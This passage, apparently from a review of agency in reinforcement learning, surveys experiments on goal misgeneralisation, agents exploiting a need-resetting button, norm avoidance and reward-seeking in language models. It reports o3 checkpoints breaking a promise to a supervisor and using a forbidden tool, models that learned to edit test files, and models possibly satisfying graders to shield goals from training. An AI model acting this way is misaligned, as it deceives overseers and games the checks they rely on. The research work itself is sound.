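A thermostat by itself fails the test, because it would go on switching the heater as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but a frozen policy generally is not, because it can't respond to a change in what its actions do.

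If the owners swap the courtyard robots' labels, the frozen robots behave as before, and only retraining reverses their behaviour. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. A robot that kept learning could adapt to the swap by itself and so pass the test, but it would still be adapting to labels that people wrote.

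MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree along eight dimensions, including the range of available choices, influence on the world, adaptation and self-preservation. A satellite navigation system is somewhat goal-directed but has no drive to preserve itself. They note that language models can learn some things from a prompt, so a model with frozen weights may still adapt within a conversation. Enactive writers instead make self-preservation the basis of the other dimensions.

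### Limits, trade-offs and reasons

A limit does not by itself remove an agent's self-direction. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) characterises autonomy by the factors that restrict it, since what any agent can decide for itself always depends on its circumstances. The delivery robot's limit restricts its use of the bridge but leaves many policies open.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built by optimisation can't be agents. An agent must treat some boundaries as off limits whatever the gain, and must halt when it is about to cross one. Optimisation puts everything on a single scale, so enough reward can outweigh any boundary. Sarma concludes that such systems, including language models trained on human feedback, are instruments.

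The argument describes a Lagrangian penalty well, because the multiplier is an exchange rate between reward and cost. It is less convincing for a filter that removes an action regardless of its expected reward. Sarma would class such a filter as a fixed rule, which, unlike a norm, can't cover every new situation. But the conclusion then depends on the difference between rules and norms rather than on optimisation. A frozen policy also need not maximise anything while it runs, so tests are needed to show whether it stays within a boundary when the reward for crossing it rises.

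In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik raise a different concern about reasons. Someone who gives money to doctors because people are dying responds fittingly. Someone who gives the same amount to look good does not, although the action is equally right. A reinforcement learning agent can only justify an action by saying that it maximised its reward. Either courtyard robot could report a risk score for stepping onto the forbidden surface, but the score doesn't include a reason for forbidding it.

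### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the dispute remains even when everyone agrees on what a system does, because each account asks for something different.

| System | Evaluates its own behaviour | Agent on the causal account | Maintains itself in the enactive sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard robot, frozen | yes | generally not | no |
| Courtyard robot, still learning | yes | yes | no |
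| Battery robot, still learning | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | in a minimal sense | yes | yes |

Which column deserves the name "self-direction" is a question of definition that no experiment on the courtyard robots could settle. Whether reward is inside or outside the agent is also a question of definition. Sutton and Barto put it outside because the agent can't change it at will, and Singh and colleagues put it inside because the body generates it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent always depends on such choices, including where to draw the system's boundary. The failure indicator is outside if the boundary encloses only the policy and inside if it encloses all the software on the robot, but a person wrote it either way.

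Other questions have answers that don't depend on the definition. Researchers can test whether a restraint changes when they change the label and retrain, whether it lasts when they remove the filter, and whether a robot recharges when no label requires it. They can also check whether agents like those in OpenLife ever cover their own costs.

The enactive claim that only self-maintenance makes a standard an agent's own is mainly a proposal about how to use the word. The enactive position also includes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Candia-Rivera expects machines that regulate their internal states to be more robust in changing environments.

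## Experiments that separate the external criterion from what was learned

People wrote the courtyard robots' labels, but that doesn't show what the robots learned from them. In ordinary training, the external criterion and the learned standard lead to the same actions. A robot whose label marks grass as a failure keeps off the grass whether its critic has learned to recognise grass, the colour green or soft ground. Watching the robot for longer doesn't help if all the grass is green and soft. To find out which standard the behaviour follows, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the possible standards lead to different actions.

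### Pulling two standards apart

Suppose that in training all grass is green and all paving is grey. The critic may have learned to recognise either grass or the colour green. To find out which, the experimenter stops the robot from learning any further and tests it on dead, brown grass and on paving painted green.

| What the critic learned | Green grass | Grey paving | Brown grass | Green paving |
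|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is a failure | avoids | crosses | avoids | crosses |
| Green is a failure | avoids | crosses | crosses | avoids |

Only the last two columns distinguish the standards. A robot that crosses brown grass may have learned a different rule, even if its behavior matched its label in every training episode. Even a robot that passes the test might have learned to avoid soft ground, because the test rules out only the standards under which it would have behaved differently.

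This experiment changes the agent's surroundings. Others give the agent a new way to satisfy a signal, or change what it has learned about the criterion.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran right. It could still get through the level but had not learned to pursue the coin.

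The reward function was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. The problem was that the coin was always in its usual position in the training levels, so going to the coin and going to that position earned the same reward. The test shows that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems that can represent their own training. It compares the coin agent with a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The standard remedy is to add training examples in which the shortcut fails, such as levels with the coin on the left. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work on a model whose shortcut is to work out what the grader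 will reward. Such a model can use the same shortcut to earn full reward on the new examples, so training may leave the shortcut in place.

### A need that the agent can satisfy directly

Yoshida and colleagues give an agent homeostatic rewards for reducing a bodily drive. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether such a signal stays linked to the task it is meant to support.

In the main task, DoorKey, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns up to 1 for succeeding, and more for succeeding quickly. Metoyer added three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening doors. Each need $h_k$ starts at 0.5, grows at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The drive and the extra reward are

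$$D_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} h_{k,t}^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Metoyer then made an otherwise useless action set all three needs to zero, to separate the signal from the task.

#### Why ignoring the task doesn't pay

The extra reward has a ceiling. When the rewards for a whole episode are added up, every intermediate drive cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

The starting drive is $3 \times 0.5^2$, or 0.75. Pressing the button on the first step earns all of it as reward. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps and the drive reaches 0.03. The agent gradually loses 0.03 in reward over those steps, and pressing again only returns what it lost, so its total reward cannot exceed 0.75, with or without discounting.

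An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn at most 0.75, while one that presses the button once or twice and then solves the task earns both rewards. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found that each had a solution worth at least 1.46 after discounting, so the combined reward favoured solving the task even with the button available.

#### What the agents did

Adding the button reduced the number of training runs that solved DoorKey from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

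The DoorKey agents with a button still picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes, but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum available from the needs and almost nothing from the task.

The agents' policies were still nearly random, however, with entropy at 95% to 99% of the maximum. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from choosing among seven actions at random. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19% to 27% of steps. Metoyer concludes that the algorithm failed to learn the task and that it adjusted how often it pressed the button to how fast the needs grew.

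A possible explanation is that a random policy presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which already keeps the needs low. The random policy rarely reaches the goal, so the task reward may have too little influence on learning. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

The needs were useful as long as the agent could not satisfy them directly. In one setting, the task reward alone led to success in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1. Metoyer then charged the agent for each press in that setting:

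| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes at a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best plan stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, so behaviour changed in roughly the right range. The penalty was fixed, like the fine for the self-driving car, and it worked here because the benefit of tampering had a known maximum.

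#### Following a signal at a loss

The agents could also neglect the task when there was no button. When the needs grew by 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which relieved the need to grasp, but none did this at 1/160. In similar loops at a growth rate of 1/20, agents lost about 1.3 to 1.5 per episode from all three needs combined, because the other two stayed near their maximum.

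These agents fell short of both the designer's goal and the standard set by their own reward function, so a learned habit can differ from its training signal as well as from the purpose behind that signal. The habit did not persist in KeyCorridor. In DoorKey it also disappeared when Metoyer switched off a common rescaling step in the learning algorithm, so it depended on details of the training.

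The study covers two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, and 9 of its 23 registered hypotheses failed. The software missed door openings during the first training episode in each of 16 parallel environments, and the effect on the results is unknown. None of the agents had a safety critic. For an agent with one, the nearest equivalent would be an action that lowers the critic's score without lowering the risk, such as turning a camera away from a hazard.

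### Avoiding the conditions under which a norm applies

An agent can also obey a rule by making sure it doesn't apply. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, because the agent may learn to game the norms. The thesis develops agents that learn under the supervision of advisers, which weigh arguments about whether a norm holds in the current context, so a norm can have exceptions.

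Suppose the courtyard robot may cross the grass only when its battery is low. It could waste power on the way to the courtyard and then take the shortcut. Its violation count would stay at zero, although the owners meant the exception for emergencies. To detect this, an experimenter would have to compare how often the robot arrives with a low battery against how often a robot with no rule about grass does.

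Alcaraz's test settings vary whether the agent or an outside cause cancels the norm, and whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists. The first variation distinguishes an agent that avoids the norm from one that benefits from a lucky cancellation. The second shows whether the agent needed the exception to reach the goal. These tests examine what the agent does about a norm's conditions, but they don't show whether it represents the norm's purpose at all.

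### Whether a language model follows its grader

The experiments by Lee and colleagues did not establish whether a model had learned to seek its judge's approval. Højmark and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research and at OpenAI tried to measure this. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

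Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a simulated boat that earned reward by spinning in circles. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model may leave software tests unaltered only because it expects a grader to catch cheating. That model is reward-seeking even though it behaves as intended, so counting exploits would miss it.

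#### Changing beliefs in opposite directions

Højmark and colleagues trained information about the grader's preference into the model instead of stating it in the prompt, because capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. For the training, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader and another authority prefer. The documents never described how AI models respond, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

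The preferences concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred single marks and the developer preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses single marks in a share $p_1$ of its answers and the second copy in a share $p_2$, the measure is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

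Each term is a logit, the logarithm of the odds. A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader.

The second authority is needed because a model that learns only what the grader prefers may infer that users prefer the same thing, and could then adopt the style to please them. When the documents put the two in conflict, pleasing users no longer explains why the model adopts the style.

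The researchers first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Changes in the measure are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute level.

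#### Later checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly than the early ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two. Results changed relatively little in comparisons between users, leadership and European law, which left out the grader.

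The next experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and the leadership as wanting honesty, or the other way round. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in logits |
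|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it learned from any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed. The early checkpoint kept its promise more often after either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

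The choice is explicit in some transcripts. In one, the late checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, and then that the grader would run unit tests. It made the promise and used the forbidden tool. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

#### Models trained to cheat, and a failed replication

Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned in training to pass programming tests by editing the test files. The documents did not mention this method. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Learning one way to cheat was associated with a broader sensitivity to the grader in both models, but the increase was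 much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents could have side effects beyond the intended beliefs. An authority the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's written specification for its models, might have had more influence than the grader. A model may also fail to recall the documents during a complicated task.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in a course project with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. It did not replicate. Olmo may not have become reward-seeking, or the documents may not have affected it in the intended way. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous for this reason, since their own method needed extensive adjustment before it worked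 reliably. The two results together suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking but need not do so in every model.

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal representations. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which steering Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This method does not require false documents, but it depends on finding the right representation.

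#### Pleasing the grader for the sake of another goal

A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may satisfy the grader to protect some other goal from being trained away. The contrastive method can't distinguish these cases, because the model's behaviour follows the grader in both while oversight is present. The behaviour could differ once the grader no longer has any power over the model.

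In the second case, if a model considers how training will change it, it could choose its answers to limit that change. Its good behaviour in training would then be weak evidence about the goal it was protecting.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

More varied levels would have helped the coin agent, but more varied environments may encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced by about 1,000 updates, and with 1,000 environments, by about 10. A strategy that works in every environment, such as finding out what the grader checks, can be reinforced by all 10,000 in either case.

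*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at the start and still become dominant by the end of training if there is enough variety. For each tenfold drop in the starting probability, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments like the one about variety. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training pipelines.

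Like reward-seeking, arithmetic and careful reading help in many environments, so varied training should favour them too. Whether the model learns reward-seeking depends on how easily it can learn the intended skills instead. The rise across the o3 checkpoints is compatible with this account but doesn't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run without varying its range of tasks.

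### How far the results apply to safety critics

These experiments tested rewards, graders and norms, so they are only indirect evidence about safety critics. The findings on goal misgeneralisation apply most readily. A critic learns from labelled examples, so it can learn a feature correlated with the labels, such as the colour of grass, just as the coin agent learned a direction. The findings on reward-seeking apply less well, because an ordinary robot's critic has no representation of the people who label the robot's failures. A language model trained against a cost model could represent the people who label its failures.

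Some experiments on safety critics and filters changed part of the external criterion or removed a safeguard. SQRL's agent took a more direct route between the lava pits under a looser threshold, and agents with stricter limits failed less often in Conservative Safety Critics. Removing the filter in CBF-RL showed how much safe behaviour the policy retained without it. The first two results show that behaviour depends on the designer's limit. None of the experiments changed the definition of failure, so they don't show what a trained critic does when its label changes.

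For a direct test, an experimenter could take the robot that avoids grass, test its frozen critic on brown grass and green paving, then move the unsafe label from grass to paving and resume training. The number of steps before the robot's behaviour reversed would measure how strongly the old restraint persisted. However, the robot might be slow to discover that grass had become safe, because its critic would keep it off the grass. To tell a persistent critic from a lack of data, the experimenter could give a second robot recorded crossings of both surfaces with the new labels.

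The threshold needs a separate test. If the designer raises a mask's threshold after training, the same critic immediately permits more actions without having learned anything. Running the policy with the mask on and off, before and after the change, would show how much of the policy's caution came from the threshold and how much was learned.

| Study | What people set | How the standards came apart | Result | What remains open |
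|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward for a coin | Moved the coin after training | The agent still ran right | Which other target it had learned |
| Metoyer | Task reward and three needs | Added a button that resets the needs | DoorKey successes fell from 71 to 2 of 80 | Whether other algorithms fail in the same way |
| Alcaraz | Norms with exceptions | Varied who or what cancels the norm | Agents may game the norms | Whether an agent represents a norm's purpose |
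| Højmark and colleagues, o3 | Grader and training tasks | Taught opposite beliefs about the grader | The gap in broken promises grew from 16 to 78 points | Whether other training runs show the same trend |
| Højmark and colleagues, cheating models | Programming tests | Used the same method on style | The shift towards the grader grew from 33 to 86 points, and from 2 to 15 | Why the two models differ so much |
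| vigji | Olmo 3's published training | Repeated the method before and after reinforcement learning | The effect did not replicate | Whether the model or the method explains this |
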